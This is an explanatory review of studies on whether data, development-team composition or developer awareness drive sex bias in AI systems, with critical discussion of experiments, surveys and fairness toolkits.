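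Something similar could happen with test scores if a company hired men who would score at least 250 in mathematics but only those women who would score at least 280. The women it hired would probably have a higher average score than the men, so a model trained on employees' scores could overestimate female applicants' scores. This bias would be the opposite of the one in the experiment, where the programmers' data reinforced a stereotype against women.

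All the programmers had accurate labels, because the scores came from a standardised test. The experiment therefore did not test how programmers deal with biased labels, such as those in hiring records that reflect recruiters' prejudices. Biased labels may be harder to notice than a shortage of women in a dataset, because programmers can easily count the women but a wrong label looks like any other.

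### What the programmers could not choose

The researchers chose the prediction task, the examples and the labels, so the programmers controlled little beyond how they processed the data and trained the model. A programmer who understood sex bias well might have objected to predicting mathematics scores from biographical details at all, or asked for a better sample, but neither would have counted as a solution to the homework.

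The experiment would therefore miss any benefit that diverse teams gain by collecting better data. It may also understate the value of awareness, since a reminder about bias can help developers more when they can gather new examples than when they can only adjust existing ones.

None of the four groups received both representative data and a reminder about bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies that have already improved their data would gain anything by also reminding developers. A reminder might be useless when the data has no flaw to correct. But it might also help more, because programmers with good data responded more strongly to incentives and could have responded more strongly to advice too.

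### The registered plan and later versions

Cowgill and colleagues describe the study as preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan in advance to limit their freedom to pick favourable results. However, according to the public registry, they registered the plan on 20 May 2019, 17 days after the experiment began. This is a fairly minor problem, because the experiment was due to continue until November.

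The plan and the paper agree on the four groups but differ in other ways:

| | Public plan | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 464 (264 students and 200 freelancers) | About 400, including 60 freelancers |
| Outcomes | Accuracy of predictions | Accuracy, bias and correlation between errors |
| Comparison by programmers' gender | Yes | Yes |
| Audit that changes only gender | Not mentioned | Yes |
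| Test of implicit bias | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Averaging of two models | Not mentioned | Yes |

The plan included the main comparison between flawed and representative data, and the comparison between men and other programmers. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua also anticipated that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the technical guide, which makes the guide's disappointing result more credible. The averaging result deserves more caution, because the public plan does not mention this analysis and researchers who look for correlations within several demographic groups have several chances to find one by luck. However, part of the registration is not public, so Cowgill and Dell'Acqua may have planned the analysis there.

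The numbers in the paper are not quite consistent. Dividing 8.2 million predictions by 20,000 people gives 410 programmers, but if 60 freelancers were 20% of the total, there were only 300. This discrepancy makes it harder to judge how precise the comparisons between smaller groups are, but it does not undermine the main finding.

The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Cowgill's CV from May (2026) lists only a 2020 conference publication for it, which an earlier CV marks as "abstract only". Dell'Acqua's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), has a chapter on the sources of AI bias and what managers can do about it, which is probably a later version of the same work. There appears to be no published replication, so nobody knows whether data would still matter more than programmers if the flaw or the task were different, or if the programmers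 could choose their own data.

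## Do mixed development teams build less biased systems?

There is little direct evidence either way. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men, but their programmers worked alone. Research on teams consists mainly of interviews with developers, counts of women among authors, and one small experiment on sexual orientation. None of it tests whether systems from mixed teams have smaller accuracy gaps between women and men. There are plausible reasons mixed teams might do better at some stages of development, and studies of medical papers and patents support one of them.

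### How many AI developers are women?

In most published figures, women hold between a fifth and a third of AI jobs. The newest figures come from LinkedIn. According to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), women made up 26% of hires into AI roles in the United States in 2025, and half of hires into other jobs. Fortune (2026) and the newsletter The Persistent give LinkedIn's figures for particular jobs, and WomenTech Network lists figures for everyone LinkedIn classes as an AI professional.

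| Who is counted | Women's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals, United States, 2025 | 34.3% | WomenTech Network |
| AI professionals, worldwide, 2024 | 30.5% | WomenTech Network |
| New hires into AI roles, United States, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| Directors of AI | 26% | Fortune |
| Heads of AI | 20% | Fortune |
| Members of technical staff | 18% | Fortune |
| Executives in AI roles at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% | The Persistent |

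Several AI companies call their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff", so the 18% may be the closest figure to the share of women among the people who build the best-known models. An "AI company" here is one where at least a tenth of jobs are AI-related.

The figures differ mainly because they count different people. If women are 34.3% of American AI professionals but only 26% of new hires, hiring should be lowering their share, provided both figures cover the same kinds of work. They may not, since a person can list AI skills on a LinkedIn profile while working in another job. All these figures leave out people who do not use LinkedIn, and they depend on how members describe their own work.

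Sources disagree about whether the share of women in AI is rising. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), which uses LinkedIn data, reports that the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports no meaningful progress in any country since 2010. It singles out Saudi Arabia (32.3% women), Australia (30.1%) and Canada (29.6%) for their relatively high shares. The AI Index appears to count people who publish AI research or file patents, so both reports could be right if more women are using AI in other jobs but not entering AI research at a higher rate.

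None of these figures describes teams. If women were 26% of developers and companies formed teams at random, about 22% of five-person teams and 5% of ten-person teams would include no women. Companies do not form teams at random, so all-male teams are probably more common than that. Still, a large share of teams may already be mixed, if one woman is enough to make a team mixed. Anyone who claims that mixed teams build less biased systems therefore has to specify how mixed a team must be.

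### What counts as a diverse team?

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, point out that "diversity" has several meanings, which can rank the same teams in different orders. They discuss three:

- **Egalitarian.** A team is most diverse when each group has the same number of members.
- **Representative.** A team is diverse when its make-up matches that of a reference population, such as the workforce or the people who will use the system.
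- **Normic.** A team is more diverse the further it departs from the group that has traditionally held power.

A common egalitarian measure is Blau's index. If *p* is the share of women in a team, then:

Blau's index = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

The index is 0 for a team of one sex and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the numbers are equal. Three teams of ten would compare as follows:

| Team | Blau's index | Match with US hires into AI roles (26% women) | Departure from a male norm |
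|---|---|---|---|
| 5 women, 5 men | 0.50 | Poor | Moderate |
| 3 women, 7 men | 0.42 | Close | Small |
| 10 women | 0 | Very poor | Greatest |

The choice of diversity measure can hide an effect. A team of three women and seven men has the same Blau's index as a team of seven women and three men. If Leavy is right that women notice bias against women because it may harm them, the second team should do better at preventing it, but a researcher who used Blau's index would treat the two teams as identical. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, researchers often use such measures out of convention, without considering whether they suit the question.

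Leavy's argument fits the normic meaning best. Its academic basis is standpoint theory, which holds that members of marginalised groups can sometimes understand an institution's faults better than the people who benefit from it. Supporters of the theory think that belonging to such a group makes this understanding more likely, but that a person also has to engage with the issue. If so, the number of women in a team is only a rough guide to how well the team understands sex bias.

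### How could team composition affect bias?

A team's make-up could influence which problem it works on. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because of racial disparities in access to care and spending. Using painkiller prescriptions to measure pain would be a similar mistake if doctors undertreated women. A team member who had been refused pain relief might object to that measure before anyone collected the data.

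However, the people who choose the problem often do not build the model. American state governments, for example, tend to decide what a model of reoffending should predict and then hire an outside company to develop it. Adding women to the company's engineering team would come too late to influence that decision.

Mixed teams might also notice more of the harms a system could cause, partly because people with different lives know different things. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe a further effect that does not depend on differences in knowledge. Members of a homogeneous group tend to assume that their colleagues share their information and views, so they leave things unsaid, and they feel more pressure to agree. People who expect their colleagues to differ are less likely to leave out important information. On this account, a woman who joins an all-male team could improve its work even if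 she knew nothing special about sex bias, because the men would explain assumptions they had previously taken for granted.

This effect depends on people talking to each other and on a task that leaves room for judgement, and the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues had little of either. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that the experiment disguised the names of the variables. A programmer who cannot tell which column records gender will find it hard to check a model's results by gender, even if she wants to.

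Finally, people with different blind spots can catch more mistakes between them. Suppose that two reviewers each notice half of the faults in a system. The share that at least one of them notices is:

share noticed = share noticed by the first + share noticed by the second − share noticed by both

If two reviewers each notice half of a system's faults, the share they find together depends on how much their findings overlap. If they notice the same faults, the pair finds 50%. If what one notices is unrelated to what the other notices, their findings overlap on 25% of the faults, so the pair finds 75%. If their findings do not overlap, the pair finds every fault. Averaging a model built by a man with one built by a woman improved accuracy for a similar reason.

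A team can correct only the faults that its members mention and take seriously. In the 75% example, if colleagues ignored half of the extra faults that the second reviewer found, the total would fall to 62.5%. There is some reason to expect colleagues to do this. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a study by Hofstra and colleagues of three decades of American doctoral dissertations. In that study, students from underrepresented groups were more likely to produce innovative work, but other researchers discounted their work.

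Research on teams in general does not show that diversity reliably improves performance. The meta-analyses that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite found average effects ranging from positive to slightly negative. Gender diversity helped more where power was fairly equal. Mixed groups can reach better answers while feeling less comfortable and less certain, so asking a team how well it is working could give the opposite result from testing its work. They may also take longer to agree, which can improve a decision but may conflict with a company's deadlines.

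### What developers say about their teams

Many developers believe that diverse teams build fairer systems. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes questioned 25 professionals at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal. The 16 men, eight women and one non-binary person worked on four AI projects: translating sign language, modelling equipment for an oil and gas company, using language models in education, and recognising faces for a cosmetics company.

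In one of their examples, having a deaf colleague led a team to rethink how people would interact with its system. In another, a team added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to a dataset that had left them out. Two participants said that teams with both women and men had uncovered assumptions in a system's logic, such as defaults based on men's experience.

These accounts show how a colleague's experience can change a design, and the example of the deaf colleague illustrates the knowledge mechanism well. But nobody measured whether the resulting systems were less biased, or compared the teams with homogeneous ones, which might have found the same problems through user testing. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little evidence to examine gender separately from other kinds of diversity.

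The participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The interviews were not anonymous, and the subject was how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias. No participant described any conflict or tension due to diversity, although earlier studies of software teams have found both. The description of the data is also not entirely consistent. At least 22 people gave live interviews of 23 to 42 minutes, which should have produced more than eight hours of recordings, but the paper reports less than five.

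Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, heard similar views from 21 people, nine of them women, who develop AI for healthcare in 13 countries. Participants argued that teams without women overlook women's health needs. One said that women carry out most AI projects but men create most of the databases, a distinction the three-source account usually misses. If this is right, a mixed team could still build a biased model from data that a mostly male group had chosen and labelled. This study did not measure bias in any system either.

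### An experiment with pairs of students

The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, though it concerned sexual orientation rather than sex. The researchers randomly assigned 54 software engineering students to 27 pairs and gave them a case in which a fictional bank wanted an AI system to help approve loans. Each pair spent about an hour discussing 24 proposed features. Eight promoted equal treatment, such as considering other kinds of data for customers with little credit history. Another eight risked discrimination, such as extra scrutiny for applicants from poor neighbourhoods. The other eight were neutral.

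The pairs scored each feature from 1 (do not build it) to 4 (high priority). Afterwards, the students privately answered questions about themselves. In 13 pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+. The researchers compared these with the other 14 pairs:

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
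| Risky features rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair choices in total (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors (fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student rejected more of the risky features but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall they made 0.42 more fair choices out of 16. Part of this pattern could be explained if these pairs scored all features more strictly. The scores for the eight neutral features would help to test this, but Magalhães and colleagues do not report them.

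The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran no statistical tests because they considered the sample too small. They still describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", which only a test could establish. They also do not report how much the pairs varied. If the standard deviation were two features, an experiment would need about 360 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.42.

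The difference in errors is even less certain, because the reported averages contain mistakes. Each pair scored 16 fair or risky features, so the averages for all the categories should total 16. They total 15.92 for one group and 16.08 for the other, which amounts to one feature too few in the first group and one too many in the second. If both mistakes are in the error counts, the correct averages are 2.23 for pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student and 2.21 for the others, and the apparent advantage disappears.

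The design also cannot separate the effect of mixing students in a pair from the effect of including an LGBTQIA+ student, because a pair of two gay men would count as diverse. If such pairs did as well as pairs with one gay and one straight student, personal experience of discrimination would be a better explanation than mixing perspectives.

The researchers chose which kind of diversity to analyse after the task. They had also asked about gender, race, disability, neurodivergence and social background, but chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. These groups may have differed in their balance of women and men as well. The paper's title, which states that diversity promotes fairness, therefore claims much more than the results support.

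The task itself would suit a study of developers' sex, and it covers a stage that the experiment with programmers left out. Researchers could randomly assign students to all-male, all-female and mixed pairs and use features that might disadvantage women or men.

### Who develops medical tools?

Most people who develop medical prediction tools are men, and men are often a majority of the patients in the underlying studies. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 690 instruments on MDCalc, the website of medical calculators. An instrument might estimate how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a heart attack. Most are simple scores and not what people usually mean by AI. The typical instrument uses five pieces of information, and the oldest dates from 1917.

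The participants in the studies behind these instruments were 55% male. Of 374 instruments with figures on sex, 242 (65%) came from studies with more men than women. The authors were 71% male. The researchers had ChatGPT infer each author's sex from their name, and its answers matched the pronouns on 80 of the 81 personal web pages they could check. They left out 125 instruments whose authors' names were unusable, for instance because a paper gave only initials.

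*Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar share among people who publish clinical AI research. The team used software to identify 7,314 relevant papers from 2019 and infer the sex of the first author, who usually did most of the work, and the last author, who is usually the senior researcher. Men were 73.6% of first authors and 79.5% of last authors. The paper gives a combined figure of 74.1%, although equal numbers of first and last authors would give about 76.6%. The software could not assign a sex to every name, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

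Neither study tested whether tools from teams with more women work better for women. Obra and colleagues did not examine how accurate the instruments are for either sex. They regard the link between authors and bias as weaker than that between participants and bias, and suggest that authors may influence bias indirectly, through the outcomes they study and the patients they enrol. Celi and colleagues write that the consequences for patients are still unknown.

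The two findings about the instruments do not establish that male authors enrolled too many men. A researcher could check whether instruments with more female authors also had more female participants, but even a strong correlation could mislead. Medicine once had fewer women researchers, and American policy once discouraged researchers from enrolling women who could become pregnant. Older instruments may therefore have fewer female authors and fewer female participants, even if the authors' sex did not affect whom they enrolled. Comparing instruments from the same years and for the same diseases would reduce this problem.

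The next step would be to test each instrument on new groups of women and men. A study with 45% women is not necessarily a source of bias. In the X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, accuracy for women fell clearly when only 25% of the images were of women, a much larger imbalance than the average among these instruments. However, the studies behind 25 of the instruments included only one sex. Most of these studies dealt with conditions such as ovarian cancer or testicular torsion, but one produced a widely used rating scale for depression.

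### Evidence from medical papers and patents

The best evidence that researchers' sex affects their work comes from outside AI and concerns what they choose to study. *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link between author gender and attention to gender and sex analysis* (Nielsen, Andersen and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 1.5 million papers and found that those with more women among their authors were more likely to analyse sex or gender. The association remained after adjustment for country, disease and area of research.

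Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, used text analysis to identify which American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 focused on women's health. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to do so than patents from all-male teams. This difference is relative, so if 10% of the all-male teams' patents had focused on women's health, 13.5% of the all-female teams' patents would have.

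Both studies support the idea that a team's composition influences which problems it studies, and both are much larger than any study of AI teams. But neither assigned people to teams at random. A woman who wants to study sex differences may join a group that already does so, in which case adding a woman to another group might not change its research.

The patent study is also about whether products are made for women. The lack of such products is a serious problem, but it is different from sex bias in the performance of an existing system. A tool to detect ovarian cancer, for example, cannot be less accurate for women than for men, because only one sex uses it. More women inventors could lead to more such tools without reducing the gap in accuracy between women and men in a pneumonia detector or a face recognition system.

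The study of medical papers is more relevant to this question. If women developers are also more likely to analyse results by sex, mixed teams may detect more bias, but they would still have to find the cause and correct it.

Developers may also have less freedom than medical researchers, who can often decide to compare women and men. An engineer may receive a fixed task, a dataset without information on sex and a single measure of success. Including women is therefore likely to have the largest effect among the people who choose products, commission datasets or decide what to test. Women's low share of senior AI jobs could matter more for bias than their share of engineering jobs, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

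### Better systems or fair access to jobs?

People support diverse teams for at least two reasons, which need different evidence. One is that such teams might build less biased systems, and the other is that women should have a fair chance of getting well-paid and influential jobs. Fortune reports that, in LinkedIn's data, a head of AI typically earns $236,000 a year and a member of technical staff about $245,000. If employers or universities treat women unfairly on the way to those jobs, that is a reason to change their behaviour whether or not the change improves any AI model.

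Job statistics do not show how much of the gap is due to unfair treatment. Measuring that would require evidence on who studies the subject, who applies, whom companies hire and who leaves. An experiment on bias in AI systems could not measure this either. Women who had faced discrimination would have just as strong a complaint even if all-male and mixed teams built equally biased systems.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against arguing for diversity on the grounds that it improves performance. That argument treats a team without women as normal and requires women to justify their presence by producing some extra benefit. A company that hires a woman to prevent bias may expect her to do this on top of her ordinary work, without the authority to change the data or delay a release. If the product is still biased, managers may conclude that diversity does not work, even though they never gave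 her the means to correct the problem.

The two aims can also require different actions. Fair access might require changes to recruitment, promotion and parental leave, which take years to affect the make-up of a workforce. A company with a biased product needs a faster remedy. While it works on its hiring, it can bring in outside reviewers or consult the people who will use the system, and measure the product's errors for women and men to judge the result.

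## Does awareness of bias change what developers build?

Awareness of bias can change how people build a model, at least in short experiments. Warnings and auditing tools have led data scientists to leave out sensitive inputs and narrow gaps between groups. But these experiments were small, and several concerned race or ethics in general rather than sex.

"Awareness" can mean that a developer knows a system may work differently for women and men, measures the results for each sex, or changes the design in response. A developer can know about bias without ever measuring it. The gaps in the heart disease models that Straw and colleagues rebuilt had gone unnoticed, although anyone with the data could have calculated them. Developers who measure a gap can still leave it alone or choose a remedy that does not work.

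### One cut-off for everyone

A single unexamined choice can create a gap even when the data contain equal numbers of women and men and every label is correct. Suppose that a blood marker rises with a disease but runs lower in women, whether they are ill or healthy. In each group, the levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units:

| | Average if healthy | Average if ill |
|---|---|---|
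| Men | 40 | 60 |
| Women | 30 | 50 |

The developers take a cut-off of 50 from an older study of men, and their software flags everyone above it. For ill men, 50 is one standard deviation below average, so the software misses 16% of them. For ill women, 50 is the average, so it misses half. Lowering the cut-off for women to 40 removes the gap. With 1,000 people of each sex, of whom 100 are ill, the results are:

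| | Cut-off | False negative rate | Ill people missed | Healthy people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| Women, before the change | 50 | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| Women, after the change | 40 | 16% | 16 | 143 |

The change finds 34 more ill women but also causes about 120 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up test.

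Choosing the cut-off from balanced data would not have solved the problem. If the developers pooled equal numbers of women and men, half of them ill, the cut-off with the fewest errors would be 45, and the software would miss 7% of ill men and 31% of ill women. To find the gap, the developers would have had to compare false negative rates between the sexes. Comparing AUCs would not have revealed it. The AUC is 0.92 for both sexes because the marker separates ill from healthy people equally well within each sex.

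Real models can also disadvantage women when women are the majority in the data. *Teaching AI, teaching bias* (Dietrich, Czok and Ilskens, 2026) cites a study of heart disease prediction in which women made up 64.5% of the 109,490 people in the development data, but the models showed gaps that disadvantaged women. It recommends checking how developers defined the outcome and how the model reaches its decisions, without assuming that one mechanism explains every gap.

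### Why deleting the sex field is not enough

Developers who worry about bias may delete the sex field so that a model cannot use it, but this does not ensure equal accuracy for both sexes. The blood test, for example, used the same cut-off for women and men and missed three times as many ill women as ill men. The developers needed to know patients' sex to correct this disparity.

Deleting the field for sex does not ensure equal treatment either, because other information can reveal a person's sex. A medical record may mention a pregnancy, and a résumé may name a women's college, as some did in the Amazon case. If recruiters marked women down in the past, a model trained on their decisions can use such clues to reproduce them without receiving the applicant's sex.

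Deleting the sex field can also prevent anyone from measuring the gap later. *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) reports that data scientists often drop demographic columns while cleaning their data. They may then be unable to match the model's predictions to people's demographic details. A developer can avoid this by keeping the sex field out of the model's inputs but storing it for testing.

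Developers cannot always use data on sex to correct a gap between women's and men's scores. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for women and men on employment tests. A developer who finds a gap in a hiring test may therefore have to change what the test measures.

### What developers know

Most developers of medical AI have heard of bias, but fewer know how to look for it. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias in Health Care*, Vorisek, Stellmach and colleagues (2023) surveyed 151 people with experience developing such systems. Three quarters had heard of bias in AI and knew specific examples. Another 20% had heard of it but could not think of an example, and 5% had never heard of it.

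The researchers also asked which ways of preventing bias the developers knew:

| Preventive measure | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| Statistical analysis | 63% |
| Methods that explain a model's output | 56% |
| Collecting sociodemographic data | 35% |
| Software that evaluates fairness | 29% |
| None of these | 17% |

When asked which details they would collect to prevent bias, 63% of the developers chose biological gender and 54% chose social gender. These answers describe intentions, and the survey did not measure whether the developers had compared results for women and men in their own projects.

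The respondents are also unlikely to be typical. They answered in 2021, and 92% worked in Germany and 69% in science rather than industry or clinics. Of the 334 people with relevant experience who began the survey, fewer than half finished it. People who cared about bias were probably more likely to finish, so the true share who knew about it may have been lower.

About 44% of the developers rated their own AI projects as fair or very fair. Of those who gave a rating below "very fair", 68% selected a lack of fair data as a reason and 45% selected a lack of knowledge. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender (p = 0.17). In their abstract, Vorisek and colleagues emphasise that gender minorities never rated their projects as fair or very fair, but this finding is based on three people.

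### What happens in software projects

Developers may know about bias and still put off testing for it. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026) looked for warning signs that professionals associate with bias. The term "bias smells" comes from "code smells", features of a program that suggest a deeper problem. The researchers interviewed or questioned 25 people on four projects at one company, observed online discussions and examined some testing documents.

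They identified six signs:

- Developers simplify the setting in which people will use the system, for example by training it only on pictures with plain backgrounds.
- The dataset contains too few examples of some groups.
- Developers rely on an unsuitable measure, such as overall accuracy.
- Testing is informal or does not cover fairness.
- Developers overlook the diversity of the people who will use the system.
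- The development team is homogeneous.

Participants said teams often postponed or skipped fairness tests, particularly when the company had no policy requiring them. One participant said a model could be 90% accurate and still misclassify every member of one class.

This list includes all three parts of the three-source account, but only weakly supports it. The study records what professionals believe, and nobody measured whether projects with more warning signs produced more biased systems. The participants also appear to be the same 25 people whose views on team diversity were the basis of the earlier interview study, so the two papers do not provide independent support.

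### How often do developers report results by sex?

Publications and regulatory documents show whether developers reported comparing women and men, but some may have made the comparison without reporting it. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined 903 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Of these, 505 came with a clinical performance study, and 29% of those studies provided sex-specific data.

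Research papers have similar gaps. Many of the ophthalmology studies mentioned earlier did not report patients' sex, let alone accuracy for each sex. Guidance for developers can also omit sex and gender. Dietrich and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies on frameworks for healthcare AI, of which 22 explicitly considered sex or gender.

European buyers may also lack the information to judge a product. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) cites a study of radiology software with the CE mark, which such software needs to be sold in the European Union. Public documents about the software often omitted details of its training data and limitations. A hospital could not tell from such documents whether the developers had trained the software mainly on data from men.

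### Does documentation help engineers notice bias?

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed datasheets, which are standard documents that describe what a dataset contains, how people collected it and which uses it suits. One aim was to reduce bias, since engineers often work with data that somebody else collected.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet makes engineers more likely to notice ethical problems. She gave 23 machine learning engineers and students a fictional task from a jewellery chain that wanted software to detect faces in its shops, recognise repeat offenders and identify suspicious behaviour. They received 171 photographs, of which 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All had about 25 minutes to explore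 the material while thinking aloud.

| | With a datasheet (11) | Without a datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised any ethical issue unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Raised biased training data unprompted | 5 | 4 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.22). The difference in the second row is even smaller, although the datasheet stated that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. Four participants raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, so it prompted some people to raise issues. But the experiment provides little evidence that datasheets help engineers notice a shortage of women in particular.

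By the end of the sessions, after Boyd had asked directly about ethical or legal issues, all but one of the 23 participants had named at least one. Most of them could therefore recognise a problem but did not always mention it while they worked. A direct question at the right moment might achieve as much as a long document. However, the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to bias in policing.

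The participants disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted equal numbers of photographs from each group, while others wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, the US population or, in one case, the population of criminals. Only two aimed for similar accuracy across groups. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, although one then pointed out that facial features differ too. Nobody had to build a model, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these plans would have worked.

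Outside experiments, engineers may not have a datasheet to read. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, an interview study of 14 practitioners at a large technology company, found that they largely improvised their documentation and wanted a format that would fit into their existing tools.

### Warnings during the work

Warnings that appear while people write code have had clearer effects. Harrison and colleagues built Retrograde, an extension for JupyterLab, which many data scientists use to write and run code. Retrograde detects when a dataset contains characteristics such as race or gender, when missing data are related to these characteristics, and when a model performs differently across groups.

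The researchers asked 51 data scientists to build a model that would approve or reject loan applications. Some saw the warnings throughout the task, some only at the end and some not at all. Those who saw them throughout were much less likely to use characteristics such as race as inputs. Their models also had smaller racial gaps in F1 score, a measure that combines the share of true cases a model catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

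Participants who saw no warnings did not calculate the same information themselves, although anyone with the data could have done so. This supports the distinction between knowing about bias and measuring it. The warnings also made people more sceptical of their models and less comfortable deploying them. This is useful if a model is flawed, but the study did not test whether participants would have stopped a real company from using one.

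*Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows* reports a smaller experiment with a weaker outcome measure, the number of sensitive inputs people used. In it, 34 people had ten minutes to build a mortgage model with a simplified tool. Some saw a notice whenever they selected an input such as race or gender, followed by charts that explained the finished model. They used significantly fewer of these inputs than the others. But as the blood test shows, a model that ignores sex can still be much less accurate for women, so using fewer sensitive inputs does not necessarily reduce bias.

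### Fairness toolkits and stories about bias

A fairness toolkit is software that compares a model's results across groups, and some toolkits also offer methods to reduce the gaps. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had twelve data scientists build models to predict credit risk and income. The study compared three conditions: a toolkit called Aequitas, a short story about bias, and no help. The story for the credit task described discrimination in lending, including unfair offers to women.

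Both the story and the toolkit increased responsible practices, such as checking the data for bias, and neither reduced accuracy. The toolkit improved the models' fairness scores more than the story did (p < 0.01), but it required more mental effort. The story motivated people more. These differences would make sense if developers learn why bias matters from a story and where it is from a toolkit.

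The story and the toolkit also worked better for participants who could relate to the disadvantaged group. This fits Leavy's argument that people who may be harmed by bias are more likely to act on it, and suggests that awareness could affect members of the same team differently. But the study had only 12 participants and three conditions, so one or two unusual people could have produced this result.

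A toolkit can also narrow developers' attention. Dong and colleagues cite interviews by Balayn and colleagues, who found that toolkits made people more aware of unfairness but could encourage a "checkbox culture". A developer might make one fairness score acceptable without asking why the groups differed. A developer who checks only one score would also miss cases where correcting one gap widens another, as happened with the pneumonia detector.

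*From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that developers' intention to use fairness toolkits depended mainly on whether they expected the toolkits to reduce bias, and that habit affected both intention and actual use. This suggests that a company might increase use more by making bias checks a routine part of testing than by repeating that fairness matters.

Experienced developers can be wrong about which practices will make a system fairer. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) tested practices that machine learning experts had rated as good for fairness and found that the effects varied across datasets and fields. Developers therefore have to measure bias again after trying a remedy.

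### Does ethics training work?

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether a course on ethics or bias narrows the gap between women and men in the models its students later build. Dietrich and colleagues propose such a course for master's students in public health, many of whom will use AI systems or advise on them rather than build them. It would teach students to recognise, explain, evaluate and address bias, and to reflect on their own responsibility. The researchers say that nobody has tested it yet.

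Other evidence comes from students' own reports. Dong and colleagues cite Value Cards, a teaching kit that uses scenarios to help people weigh accuracy against fairness. Participants said it made them more motivated to act responsibly. Motivation matters, but developers also need to know which steps to take, such as comparing false negative rates or lowering a cut-off.

In the closest experiment on finished models so far, Cowgill and colleagues gave programmers a reminder about bias or a technical guide, with mixed results. A better test of training would randomly assign developers to a course on bias or on another subject, then give both groups an apparently unrelated task some months later. The researchers would record whether each developer checked the results by sex, what they changed, and how large the final gap was.

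Ethical checklists have the same gap in evidence. A checklist could turn a vague concern into a specific task, such as reporting the false negative rate for each sex, but a developer could also tick the box without doing the work. Testing whether checklists change what developers build would require examining the models as well as the completed forms.

### Managers who reject AI

Managers who learn about bias may reject a system instead of asking developers to improve it. This could increase bias if the people who then make the decisions are more biased than the system.

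In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) tested how arguments about bias affect business decisions about software. They surveyed about 500 American adults with management experience. Each read two fictional cases, one about hiring software at a technology company and one about lending software at a bank. In the hiring case, 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men. The existing human process was even more unequal, but only some participants had access to that information.

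Before the second case, a random third of the participants read an essay arguing that nobody can fully remove bias from AI. Another third read an essay arguing that AI may be less biased than people. The rest read neither. The online appendix by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz gives these effects, in standard deviations, compared with reading no essay:

| | "Bias is inescapable" | "Compare AI with people" |
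|---|---|---|
| Strength of recommendation to adopt | −0.28 | +0.19 |
| Rating of the technology's impact | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| Choice to adopt or not | −0.08 | +0.14 |
| Perceived risk of lawsuits or bad publicity | +0.19 | −0.12 |

The essay on inescapable bias made managers recommend the software less strongly. The effect was about the same when they imagined that engineers had spent six more months trying to make it fairer. Some analyses also suggest that readers of this essay were less interested in seeing how unequal the human process was.

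The abstract's claim that such arguments lead managers to "abandon AI" is stronger than the results support. When managers had to choose between the software and the existing process, the essay's effect was small and not statistically significant. The two essays also came from different magazines and differed in more than their main argument, so the experiment cannot show which part of either essay changed people's minds.

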